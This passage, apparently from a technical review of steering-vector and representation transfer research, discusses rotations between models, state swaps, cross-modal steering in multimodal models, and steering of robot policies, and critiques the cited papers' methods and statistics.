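Two other papers give some independent reason to expect rotations. *Features of SAEs are universal* describes nine copies of the 70-million-parameter model Pythia, each trained from a different random start. A sparse autoencoder made for one copy fails completely on another, with a negative reconstruction score, although the copies have learned the same features. The paper attributes this to each copy having its own unknown rotation. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, LeCun (2026) proved that certain separately trained networks, which learn to predict the representation of one observation from another, learn the same representation up to one rotation. The theorem guarantees this match when both observations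 show the same scene. For other pairings, it only limits how large the misalignment can be. Language models predict the next token from the same document, which LeCun treats as a worse pairing, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they match.

Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, draws a much stronger conclusion from Cheng and colleagues' results, claiming that networks are "converging on the same neurons" and that companies are paying billions for near copies of one AI. The experiment replaced one activation and let the target's own layers do the remaining computation. It did not compare neurons, and the need for a rotation shows that individual coordinates do not match. It also covered only base models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how well the method works on larger models or on the instruction-tuned ones that people usually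 want to steer.

### Chains of rotations and smaller subspaces

If a rotation R₁ takes model A's activations to model B's and R₂ takes B's to C's, then R₂·R₁ is a rotation that takes A's to C's, provided that the models are equally wide. Cheng and colleagues found that these combined rotations kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotations fitted directly from A to C.

The second rotation in a chain loses almost no accuracy, which is surprising because a single rotation loses about a quarter of what the target's own activation achieves. If each step lost a separate, random quarter, a chain of two would reach only about three-quarters of the direct rotation's accuracy. One explanation is that the models share part of their representation, while the rest is specific to each model. The first rotation would then lose the part specific to A, and the second would preserve the shared part. Chaining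 could also save work, since a researcher with 12 models could fit 11 rotations to one central model instead of 66 between all the pairs.

Cheng and colleagues then reduced each model's activations to their top 256 principal components and fitted a rotation between the two sets of components. This smaller rotation kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy, which means very roughly 30% of swaps succeeded. It has only 32,640 adjustable numbers, so its success is better evidence of a common structure than the full rotation's. It comes fairly close to a control interface, but the components come from facts of this kind, and other content may vary mostly along other directions.

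### Facts the target stores but fails to recall

A model sometimes fails to answer a question even though its weights contain the answer. Cheng and colleagues call these facts dark memories. When they put the source model's rotated activation for a subject into the target model, the target recalled 18% of these facts. Control methods recovered 1.1% or less, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026).

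Cheng and colleagues suggest that recall can fail because the target model builds a poor key, even when it has stored the fact. This fits the lookup account, but the swapped activation may already contain part of the answer. That possibility matters more here than in the main experiment, because a source model that has stored the fact could be supplying the answer. Repeating the swap with facts the target has never stored would be a good check, since a better key shouldn't help when there is nothing to retrieve.

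### How context moves a concept

A word's activation also depends on the text around it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, examined whether models agree on how context changes it, using 23 base models from six families with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept: w", and into five others that direct attention to something specific, such as the feelings that the word evokes. The displacement of a word is

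d(w) = (activation for w in the new prompt) − (activation for w in the neutral prompt)

Different words move in different directions. In the four models that Hu and colleagues analysed most closely, no single direction explained more than about 15% of the variance in displacements. They conclude that a single steering vector discards a lot of meaningful structure. However, the 15% figure describes only variation around the average displacement, and their other results give more support to steering vectors. The typical angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was between 38° and 50°, compared with 90° for unrelated directions, so the average is still fairly similar to most words' displacements.

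The remainder is partly predictable from a word's meaning. Concrete words such as "carpet" tend to move in directions closer to the average than abstract words do, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and the angle from the average direction. Words with many close neighbours in meaning move less.

Hu and colleagues also transported displacements from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They set aside a fifth of the words and predicted each one's displacement in the target as

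d′(w) = Σ cⱼ·d′ⱼ / Σ |cⱼ|

where d′ⱼ is the target's own displacement for training word j, and cⱼ is the cosine between the displacements of w and word j in Qwen. For example, if the displacement of "violin" in Qwen has a cosine of 0.9 with that of "piano" and 0.1 with that of "justice", and these are the only training words, the prediction for Llama is nine parts Llama's "piano" to one part Llama's "justice".

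The predictions beat both the shuffled-weight and random-vector baselines in all three targets and at all three depths tested. They were better than chance at ranking the words by how far they moved, and they captured some of what distinguished each word's direction. The baselines don't measure how good a prediction could have been, which would require repeating the prediction with cosines from the target itself.

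Cosines taken from another model worked, as one would expect if the models differed mainly by a rotation. This is a weaker test than Cheng and colleagues' because the target model supplies all the vectors and the source model supplies only the weights, much as in Kim and Han's method. Hu and colleagues also tested only prediction, and did not add a transported displacement to a running model to see whether its output changed.

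## Reasoning directions and maps that did not transfer

Cheng and colleagues fitted and tested each rotation on the same kinds of fact, so their success doesn't show whether a map fitted on one subject works on another. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) found that maps fitted on verbal questions predicted activations on mathematical questions very badly, and vice versa.

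### Correcting a student model with a teacher's states

The experiment paired each of five "teacher" models with each of four smaller "students", giving 20 pairings. The teachers were Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Granite-8B, a code model. The students were Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The verbal questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about facts and common misconceptions. The mathematical questions were 1,319 school word problems from GSM8K.

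For each pairing, Armstrong and colleagues ran both models on the same questions, rescaled the last-token activations to length 1, and used ridge regression to fit an affine map from teacher to student. They then selected the questions that the teacher had answered correctly and the student had not. While the student tried one of these again, they changed its activation to

h′ = (1 − a)·h + a·m

where h is the student's own activation, m is the teacher's mapped activation, rescaled to the length of h, and a is the strength. A strength of 1 is a full state swap, and lower strengths blend the two states. The correction rate is the share of these questions that the student now got right.

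| | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 20 pairings | 25.2% | 25.5% |
| Range | 14.0–50.0% | 8.5–43.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini with its best teacher | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B with its best teacher | 16.7% | 40.5% |

The student model that was easiest to correct on verbal questions was the hardest to correct on mathematical ones, so how well a model responds to such edits depends on the subject of the question.

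The rates are probably too high. Each is the best of 128 combinations of layers and strength, and no control used a random state. The students had failed every question in the test, so any disturbance could only raise their scores, and the rates don't account for correct answers to other questions that the same edit would have spoiled. On GSM8K, the students also had only 100 tokens for each answer, so some failures may have been unfinished solutions, which an edit could "correct" by making the student state a number sooner.

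On GSM8K, a strength of 0.25 was nearly always best, and strengths of 0.8 or more corrected no errors. Armstrong and colleagues infer that mathematical representations are more fragile than verbal ones. But they seem to have inserted the same teacher state at every token the student generated, which would make it hard for the student to work through several steps even with a good map.

### How R² can be negative

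Armstrong and colleagues measured how well a map predicts the student's activations with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Suppose the true values are 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 2, so the squared distances from the mean add up to 2.

| Predictions | Sum of squared errors | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | −3 |
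| 3, 4, 5 | 12 | −5 |

Always predicting the mean gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number, with no lower limit.

To test transfer across subjects, Armstrong and colleagues fitted each map on 200 questions, using layers three-quarters of the way through both models. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average R² of 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions and −3.83 on GSM8K, where their squared error was almost five times that of always predicting the average GSM8K activation. Maps fitted on GSM8K averaged 0.26 on new GSM8K questions and −1.73 on TruthfulQA. Transfer between the two datasets gave a negative R² in both directions for all 20 pairings.

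Armstrong and colleagues conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces, but R² values this low suggest a different explanation. If mathematical problems varied only along directions in which verbal questions do not vary, a ridge map would miss this variation and predict almost the same activation for every problem. R² would then be close to 0, unless that prediction was far from the true average.

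The last row of the table shows how this can happen. The predictions get every difference right but are all too high by 2, and R² is −5. A shared error is likely here, because word problems and factual questions surely have different average activations, and the map learned its offset from only one of them. Such an error would ruin a state swap but not a steering vector. Subtracting each subject's own averages before computing R² would show how much of the drop in R² remains. Armstrong and colleagues found a failure of prediction, and they don't report whether a verbal map can still correct mathematical answers.

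Armstrong and colleagues also tried a rotation, without subtracting each model's average or matching the two models' scales. It did even worse than a map fitted on shuffled questions, with an R² of −0.56 on TruthfulQA and −1.29 on GSM8K. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose maps included both steps.

### Geometric fit and behavioural effect

The correlation between a map's R² and its correction rate was −0.07. Armstrong and colleagues take this to mean that getting the direction right matters more than explaining variance.

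There is a simpler explanation. The formula for the edit can also be written as

h′ = h + a·(m − h)

The map was fitted to predict the student's own activation, so m − h is the map's error, apart from the rescaling. A perfect map would reproduce the activation the student already had at the end of the question, which had led to a wrong answer. Any correction has to come from the map's error, so there is little reason to expect maps with a higher R² to correct more answers.

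The correlation is also imprecise. If it was calculated from the 20 pairings, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.50 to 0.38. With the best layers for each pairing, R² ranged only from 0.62 to 0.68, and so little variation makes any relationship hard to detect.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison of maps is better evidence that a closer fit does not always make an intervention more effective. The least-squares scale minimized the squared error of their rotations, but it often made the swaps less successful than matching lengths did.

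Within one model, the similarity between steering vectors is also a poor guide to whether their effects transfer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measured the effect of one behaviour's vector on another behaviour 1,176 times across four models. The cosine between the two behaviours' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this effect. The correlation was only 0.04 when signs were ignored, so the angle weakly predicts whether a vector will raise or lower another behaviour but barely predicts by how much. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that in Gemma-3-12B, a vector from one dataset worked on others although it wasn't aligned with their vectors. In Qwen-3.5-9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned, but steering had little effect on most of the datasets.

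Pooling different tasks can also hide a relationship. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, Nadaf found a correlation of −0.19 between cosine similarity and transfer across all tasks together, but the correlations within individual tasks averaged +0.14.

*Steering Geometry* (2026) found a much stronger link. It compared seven steering methods in two models on vectors for human values, and scored each method on how closely the geometry of its vectors matched the relations between values in psychological theory. This score correlated with how well steering for one value carried over to related ones (0.84). But the correlation is based on only 14 data points, and a method's success on its target value predicted transfer almost as well (0.78). The geometry of a whole set of vectors may still be more informative than the angle between two of them.

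### Reasoning habits in an instruction-tuned model

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tried to transfer directions for reasoning habits from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepSeek made its distilled Qwen models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 samples prepared with its large reasoning model, R1 (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). The 7B version started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the two models are related, but neither was trained from the other.

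Gjølbye and colleagues used three small language models to label the sentences in the studied models' solutions to competitive programming problems with six habits, such as verifying a result or breaking the problem into subgoals. After adjusting for solution length, they used ridge regression to find a direction for each habit at layer 13 of the R1 model.

They moved these directions by "paired-token nearest-neighbor mapping" instead of copying them, even though both models have 3,584 coordinates. They give no formula, but such a method would find the tokens whose activations in the source model lie closest to the direction, then use the target model's activations for the same tokens. The table shows how strongly each moved direction correlated with the matching habit in the target's own solutions.

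| Habit | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Changing strategy | 0.031 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −0.002 |
| Correcting an error | 0.004 |
| Verifying | −0.019 |
| Restating the problem | −0.053 |
| Breaking the problem into subgoals | 0.160 |

The first four are indistinguishable from zero. The correlation for restating the problem is statistically significant but tiny, and it has the wrong sign. The subgoal direction transferred to some extent, but it explains less than 3% of the variance and correlates almost as strongly with problem difficulty (0.132).

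Gjølbye and colleagues also steered the target model with four of the directions at nine strengths. They measured accuracy, the length of the reasoning, how often each habit occurred, and whether the activations followed a more direct path on harder problems. None of these rose or fell steadily as the strength increased. They conclude that behaviour directions from one model do not work as controls in another.

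The result is mainly evidence against this way of moving directions. Each token's activation also reflects the topic, the grammar and many other features, so looking up near neighbours would transfer those too. A linear map uses every pair of activations to separate these influences.

The directions may also not have been good steering vectors to begin with. Ridge regression produces probes, which may not work for steering. In the same paper, a ridge direction for difficulty had no more effect than a random one in the R1 model it came from. Gjølbye and colleagues don't report tests of steering the R1 model with the habit directions, or the target model with its native directions, so it is unclear at which step the transfer failed.

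Even a perfect map might not have made the directions work in the other model. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They computed one backtracking vector from the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B and another from those of its R1-distilled version, using the same texts. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Either vector made the reasoning model backtrack more, but neither had this effect in the base model. Both models therefore represent whatever the vector stands for, but only the reasoning model uses it to start backtracking. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is like the base model in this respect, it could share the R1 model's directions and still not respond to them.

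### A vector that worked unchanged in two other models

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had much more success with a vector that suppresses reflection. They made it in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, starting with 541 places where a new paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". They let the model continue ten times from each place, and it began to reflect again at least eight times at only 36 of them. The vector is the average activation at those 36 places minus the average at ordinary paragraphs, after removing some directions associated with the question's content.

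They subtracted the vector at layer 20 and used it without any changes in two other 1.5B models that have the same architecture. These are the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Words per answer | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen (source) | 60.8% to 78.4% | 1,547 to 1,008 | 39.1 to 10.7 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | 66.2% to 81.6% | 1,660 to 1,147 | 76.9 to 39.8 |
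| DeepScaleR-Preview | 72.6% to 81.2% | 1,323 to 1,016 | 35.1 to 14.5 |

Zhuang and colleagues emphasise gains of 5 and 6 points for the two recipients, measured against an earlier steering method. Compared with no steering, the gains are 15.4 and 8.6 points.

Steering probably helped the models finish within the token limit more than it improved their reasoning. Zhuang and colleagues stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who built DeepScaleR, report that it scores 87.8% on the same problems without steering, above its steered score here. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, steering raised the source model's accuracy from 18.2% to 50.4%, a much larger gain than at 4,096. The drop in reflection words is therefore better evidence of transfer than the accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test random or native vectors in the two recipient models, so recovery is unknown.

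The biggest difference from the failed transfer is that these models are more closely related. DeepScaleR is a fine-tuned copy of the model that supplied the vector, and Nemotron probably is too. Inherited coordinates can explain why no map was necessary, as with the misalignment directions. The recipients are also reasoning models that already reflect a lot, so the vector only had to weaken an existing behavior. The vector was also a difference of means that had already worked in its source model.

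*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) shows how much transfer depends on the relationship between models. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, then copied them unchanged between versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which all have the same architecture. In the instruction-tuned version, vectors from the base model achieved 55% of the gain produced by vectors trained on that version itself. Vectors from the mathematics version reduced its performance, by 34% of that gain. Gjølbye and colleagues' two models are related in much the same way as the mathematics and instruction-tuned versions, so copying their directions might also have failed.

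Reasoning habits can also transfer between models that aren't copies of each other. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) constructed a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that replaces doubt with continuing the solution, then used affine maps to transfer it to the 8B, 30B and 235B Qwen3 models. With its strength tuned for each model, the direction shortened answers to 400 mathematics problems by 30–35%, while random directions sent through the same maps lengthened them by 4–7%. In the 8B model, the mapped direction cut token use by 31.9%, compared with 26.7% for a difference-of-means direction computed from that model's own activations.

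This is good evidence that the failure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct doesn't extend to reasoning habits in general, though all of Vitenko's models belong to one family and already had the habit. But the mapped direction doesn't distinguish useful checks from useless ones, and on competition problems it lowered the three larger models' accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

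## Steering between text, images and robot actions

Nearly all the vectors discussed so far came from text and changed text. A model that also handles images allows transfer between media within the same network, but sharing a network doesn't guarantee that it works. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that editing a fact through text mostly fails to change it in generated images, and that models often use different internal circuits for the same task in the two media.

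### Models that generate both text and images

Zeng and colleagues studied three unified multimodal models, which generate text and images with the same weights: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). The models represent an image as a sequence of tokens and predict them one at a time, as they do with words. UniAR's image tokens come from an encoder aligned with language, while the other two use tokens designed for reconstructing pixels.

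Each of the eight concepts had two poles, such as happy and sad or near and far. For a text vector, the researchers took 100 pairs of sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad" and averaged the differences between their last-token activations. For an image vector, they edited 100 generated images towards each pole and averaged the activations over all image tokens. They rescaled every vector to length 1 and added the same vector to generated tokens in either medium.

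A judge model scored the results by comparing each steered output with the unsteered one, without labels showing which was which. It picked the output that showed more of a randomly chosen pole. A pair scored 1 if the choice matched the direction of steering and 0 if it didn't or if the judge called a tie. The concept rate is the average score over 20 prompts. The area under the curve of this rate against steering strength is scaled so that perfect detection at every strength gives 1. Recovery here is the transferred vector's area divided by the native vector's area.

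These are the recoveries from steering the middle layers. A dash means the native vector worked too poorly for the ratio to mean much.

| Concept | UniAR, text to image | UniAR, image to text | Emu3.5, text to image | Emu3.5, image to text | Liquid, text to image | Liquid, image to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 105% | 99% | 118% | 102% | 103% | 54% |
| Age | 129% | 74% | 164% | 47% | 179% | 21% |
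| Cleanness | 94% | 92% | 89% | 33% | 140% | 44% |
| Chaos | 77% | 90% | – | 50% | 173% | 57% |
| Size | 73% | 18% | 144% | 50% | 134% | 36% |
| Depth | 85% | 96% | 135% | 56% | 79% | 59% |
| Left or right | 7% | – | – | – | – | 2% |
| Colour | 100% | 47% | 87% | 76% | 96% | – |
| Average | 84% | 74% | 123% | 59% | 129% | 39% |

Text vectors have the highest recovery relative to native image vectors in Emu3.5 and Liquid, mostly because the native image vectors there are weak. Their average area was 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Multiplying these areas by the average recoveries suggests that the transferred vectors had an area of very roughly 0.55 in Emu3.5 and Liquid and 0.7 in UniAR. Still, text vectors would usually steer images in Emu3.5 and Liquid better than native image vectors. For age, the text vector beat the native image vector in all three models,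 at every range of layers.

The ratios don't compare vectors at equal strength. To steer images, the researchers tested text vectors at up to 1.5 times the strength of image vectors in UniAR and more than three times in Emu3.5, because the models tolerated the higher strengths. In Pinto's terms, recovery is closer to comparing efficacy than potency.

Transfer from images to text depended more on the choice of layers. Average recovery reached 96% in UniAR's early layers, and 87% and 91% in the late layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid. Each figure comes from the best of three layer ranges, so it somewhat overstates how well the vectors transfer. In an earlier 2026 study, Wang and Li found that image vectors struggled to steer text, but the study mainly used a model with separate weights for images and text.

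Recovery also doesn't subtract the score of a random vector. The left-right vector from text partly makes up for this, since it had almost no effect on UniAR's images, so disturbing an image is evidently not enough to score well.

Zeng and colleagues checked output quality separately. The judge model saw only the output and rated each text for fluency and each image for visible damage, from 0 to 2. For text, the concept rate peaked at about 40% of the maximum strength. Fluency had fallen to about three-quarters of its unsteered level by that point and collapsed at higher strengths. Images degraded less, keeping about 90% of their coherence at 60% of the maximum strength, where the concept rate had passed 90% of its peak. Concept scores did not take quality into account, so the areas for text include some nearly unreadable answers. On 320 pairs that people also rated, the judge's agreement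 with the majority rating had a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Formal pictures and blurry prose

Zeng and colleagues tested several concepts in UniAR that exist in only one medium. In images, a vector for formal language, made from pairs such as "I gotta go" and "I need to go", put people in suits and replaced ordinary shoes with dress shoes. A vector for French instead of English added mansard roofs and signs in invented French-looking words. It also unintentionally made people look more feminine.

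In the other direction, a vector for low image resolution made the model's prose short and vague. One description shrank from 65 words to 36 and included "I'm not sure what I'm doing". With other vectors of the same size, including random ones, answers were 57 to 73 words long. A camera-height vector changed images cleanly but barely affected text. These are selected examples, and the low-resolution vector may represent a general lack of detail, which can occur in text as well as images.

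The transfer works even though the model represents text and images in separate regions. In UniAR's middle layers, the average representation of happy images is 53 times closer to that of sad images than to that of happy sentences. Any constant offset between the two regions cancels out of a steering vector, as a constant offset between models does. The offset between regions would probably make a state swap fail, however.

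### Emotion vectors in three vision-language models

Vision-language models take images as input but output only text. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) made vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, all with about 8 billion parameters. They used three collections of stories, two datasets of real faces, and generated portraits and scenes. They computed each vector by subtracting the average activation over all six emotions from the average for one emotion, then removing directions along which activations for neutral inputs varied a lot.

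They then showed a model a face, added a vector at the image tokens, and had it complete "They feel". They measured the change in the log-probability of the injected emotion and the average change for the other five emotions. Within one model, vectors from stories worked nearly as well as vectors from faces. In Qwen3-VL, story vectors raised the log-probability of the injected emotion by 4.77 on one face dataset, compared with 4.96 for face vectors. This was despite an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between the two sets of vectors.

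Matching vectors from Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL had a cosine of almost exactly zero. Xing and colleagues fitted one rotation to the two models' activations on 3,000 neutral faces, and another to their activations on 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a general image collection. Neither fit used the emotion vectors or their labels. The table shows the results of moving vectors from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL. The cosines compare the moved vectors with Qwen3-VL's own vectors from the same source.

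| Vector | Map | Cosine | Injected emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL's own, from faces | None | 1.00 | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| Ministral-3's, from faces | None | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ministral-3's, from faces | Random rotation | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Ministral-3's, from faces | Neutral faces | 0.70 | +4.11 | −0.77 |
| Ministral-3's, from faces | ImageNet | 0.47 | +3.33 | −0.45 |
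| Ministral-3's, from stories | None | 0.00 | +0.16 | +0.19 |
| Ministral-3's, from stories | Neutral faces | 0.21 | +2.83 | −0.45 |
| Ministral-3's, from stories | ImageNet | 0.29 | +3.01 | −0.47 |

The neutral-face map recovered 83% of the native effect for face vectors. This is good evidence of a shared representation because, unlike Huang and colleagues' concept-specific maps, a map fitted on neutral faces can't have the emotion vectors built into it. The effect is also selective. The injected emotion rose while the others fell, which general damage to the model wouldn't produce.

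But larger log-probabilities don't always change the answer. When Qwen3-VL's own vectors were tested on 3,500 images, the disgust vector made disgust the top answer on fewer than 1% of them, while the other five vectors made their target emotions the top answer on 14–60%. On another set of faces, steering changed the model's answer about emotion 47% of the time and its answer about gender only 2% of the time.

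Mapping did not help between Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. InternVL3.5's face vectors raised the injected emotion in Qwen3-VL by 4.83 without a map, 4.46 with the neutral-face map and 3.89 with the ImageNet map. For story vectors, the effect fell from 4.45 without a map to about 3.2 with either map. The two models' vectors were already similar, with a cosine of 0.71 for face vectors and 0.93 for story vectors. InternVL3.5 uses a language model based on Qwen3, which probably kept the coordinates similar, as in fine-tuned copies of one model, so an imperfect map apparently only added error.

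### Cosine as a test of transfer

Across the four pairings that involve Ministral-3, the mapped story vectors had cosines of only 0.18 to 0.29 with native ones, yet all of them steered selectively. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the later layers read an emotion only from the first of three coordinates, and compare these vectors:

| Vector | Cosine with the native vector | Change in the emotion |
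|---|---|---|
| Native: (1, 2, 0) | 1.00 | +1 |
| Mapped: (1, 0, 2) | 0.20 | +1 |
| Another: (0, 2, 0) | 0.89 | 0 |

The first two vectors have the same effect and differ only in coordinates that later layers don't use. The third is close to the native vector by cosine similarity but has no effect. Cosine similarity weights all coordinates equally, whereas steering depends on the ones that later layers use.

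Xing and colleagues have evidence that something similar happens in Qwen3-VL. They aligned the three models' vectors, averaged them for each emotion, and took the subspace spanned by the differences between the six averages, which has at most five dimensions. They then split each of Qwen3-VL's own face vectors into a part inside this subspace and a part outside it. When both parts were rescaled to equal length, the inside part raised the injected emotion by 5.39 and the outside part by 1.00. The inside part has a cosine of 0.77 with the full face vector, so the outside part's cosine must be about 0.64. The mapped story vectors had nearly three times the outside part's effect, although their cosine with the full face vector was only a third as large.

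A higher cosine doesn't reliably mean stronger steering. The neutral-face map raised the cosine between InternVL3.5's and Qwen3-VL's face vectors from 0.71 to 0.83 but weakened their effect. In Gemma-3-12B, vectors averaged over other models had a cosine of 0.63 with the native vectors and an effect of 3.59, close to the native 3.66. Vectors from single models had higher cosines, 0.70 to 0.75, but weaker effects, 2.66 to 2.90. The averages also combine seven sources of stories and images, so it is unclear whether averaging over models or over sources strengthened the effect.

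The results for unified models are also mixed. UniAR's text and image vectors for depth had a cosine similarity of 0.03, yet recovery was 85% when the text vector steered images and 96% when the image vector steered text. When text vectors steered images, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and recovery across concepts and layers was 0.76 in UniAR but negative in Emu3.5 and Liquid.

A cosine of 0.2 is also well above chance. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and random rotations of the face vectors never gave more than 0.02. The difference suggests that the two vectors share a component, though that component may not affect behaviour.

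### Distribution matching in robot policies

Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and a written instruction. In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) steered two of these models, SmolVLA and the larger π0.5, as they controlled a simulated robot arm. Both models have a vision-language part and an "action expert", which starts with random numbers and refines them into movements over ten steps. The researchers aimed to change the arm's speed or amount of vertical movement while it still completed its task.

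To slow the robot down, the method works as follows:

1. Record the action expert's activations during ordinary runs and label each with the speed of the corresponding movement.
2. Put the fastest quarter in a source group and the slowest quarter in a target group.
3. Match the source group to the target group so that the total squared distance is as small as possible, which is an optimal transport problem.
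4. During a new run, use a linear classifier to check whether the activation h already looks slow. If it doesn't, find the nearest activation in the source group and look up its match m in the target group.
5. Replace h with (1 − a)·h + a·m, where a is usually 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues used the same blend to correct student models, but took m from another model. Adding a mean difference instead would move every activation by the same amount. Suppose activations have one coordinate, with values of −3, 0 and 3 in the fast group and 9, 10 and 11 in the slow group. The means differ by 10, so adding the difference to the fast group gives 7, 10 and 13, which are more spread out than the slow group. Distribution matching maps −3 to 9, 0 to 10 and 3 to 11.

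DiMaS could both raise and lower the robot's speed in both models, and it also changed vertical movement in π0.5. Rewording the instruction and adding vectors had inconsistent effects, and attempts to speed the robot up and to slow it down often changed its speed in the same direction. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that speed can be read along a straight line in the activations but can't be steered by moving the activations along one.

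The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the mean difference was added only in the vision-language part, whereas DiMaS edits the action expert. The only linear edit tested in the action expert used a regression direction, which is a probe and may steer badly for that reason alone. Adding a mean difference in the action expert would have been the fairest test. Location matters, since even DiMaS made π0.5 faster instead of slower when applied in early and middle layers.

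### From new starting positions to new tasks

Khayatan and colleagues tested how far a fitted match could transfer in four settings. They used three sets of ten tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The Object and Spatial sets consist of picking up and placing objects, while Goal also includes pushing objects and operating a stove. The table shows where they succeeded in slowing the robot, with p < 0.01 as the threshold for a significant change.

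| Fitted on | Tested on | Significant slowing |
|---|---|---|
| One task | New starting positions in that task | All cases except SmolVLA on Goal (p = 0.09) |
| All tasks in a set | New starting positions in those tasks | All cases |
| Some tasks in a set | The set's other tasks | All cases |
| One set | A different set | All cases except π0.5 on Goal (p = 0.032) |

Fitting on many tasks gave steadier results than fitting on one, probably because activations from a single task also reflect its quirks. The change was statistically significant, but that does not mean it was large. In a further test on longer tasks, the average speed fell by 0.024 in the units of the robot's movement commands, and the success rate fell from 96% to 90%.

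Other changes transferred less well. When the researchers used a different set of tasks to make π0.5 faster, the effect on Spatial and Goal was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.494 and 0.567). Reducing vertical movement worked in most settings but caused more failures, because a robot that stays low can't lift an object into a basket. Khayatan and colleagues suggest that slowing down and moving lower are easier because the robot already does both when it grasps or places something in successful runs.

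Both models had also been fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the robot's policy had already been trained on the tasks in the hardest setting, even though those tasks weren't used to fit the match. The experiments don't show whether the match would work on tasks the policy had never learned.

### Same network, different networks, same policy

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the same weights generate text and images, so a vector can be transferred between them without a map, and mismatched coordinates can't explain a failure to transfer. UniAR's image vector for size has only 18% of the text vector's effect on text. The model probably represents size differently in the two media, or the image vector captures something else, such as how much of the picture an object fills.

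Xing and colleagues' results let us compare a change of medium with a change of network. Replacing Qwen3-VL's face vectors with its own story vectors kept 96% of the effect. Replacing them with Ministral-3's face vectors kept 83% with the neutral-face map and 67% with the ImageNet map. Ministral-3's story vectors, which change both medium and network, kept 57% and 61%, respectively. The neutral-face map was better for face vectors but slightly worse for story vectors. A map fitted on faces may align the directions along which faces vary but align others poorly, including some that story vectors use.

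DiMaS involves the smallest change, since only the task differs and the policy and its coordinates stay the same. SmolVLA and π0.5 each needed their own match, and Khayatan and colleagues did not try to transfer a match from one model to the other. That would be harder than transferring a steering vector, because the method relies on thousands of stored activations (about 3,500 in each group for one set of tasks), and each would have to be mapped to the other model.

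## Searching for a shared subspace, or training one into the model

In the experiments so far, researchers found a direction in one setting and then tried it in another. They can also search for a subspace by testing swaps and adjusting the subspace until the swaps have the intended effect. One search can cover two networks at once. Or they can skip the search and train a model to keep certain concepts at coordinates they choose.

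### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts from a guess about how a network solves its task, written as a small algorithm with named variables. To find a subspace for one of the variables, the researcher does the following:

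1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give the variable the value it has for the source input. The result is the predicted output.
3. Run the network on the base input and swap in the subspace part of its activation for the source input.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent so that the network's output moves closer to the prediction. The network's weights stay fixed.
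5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The edit is the subspace swap used throughout,

h′ = h + U·Uᵀ·(g − h)

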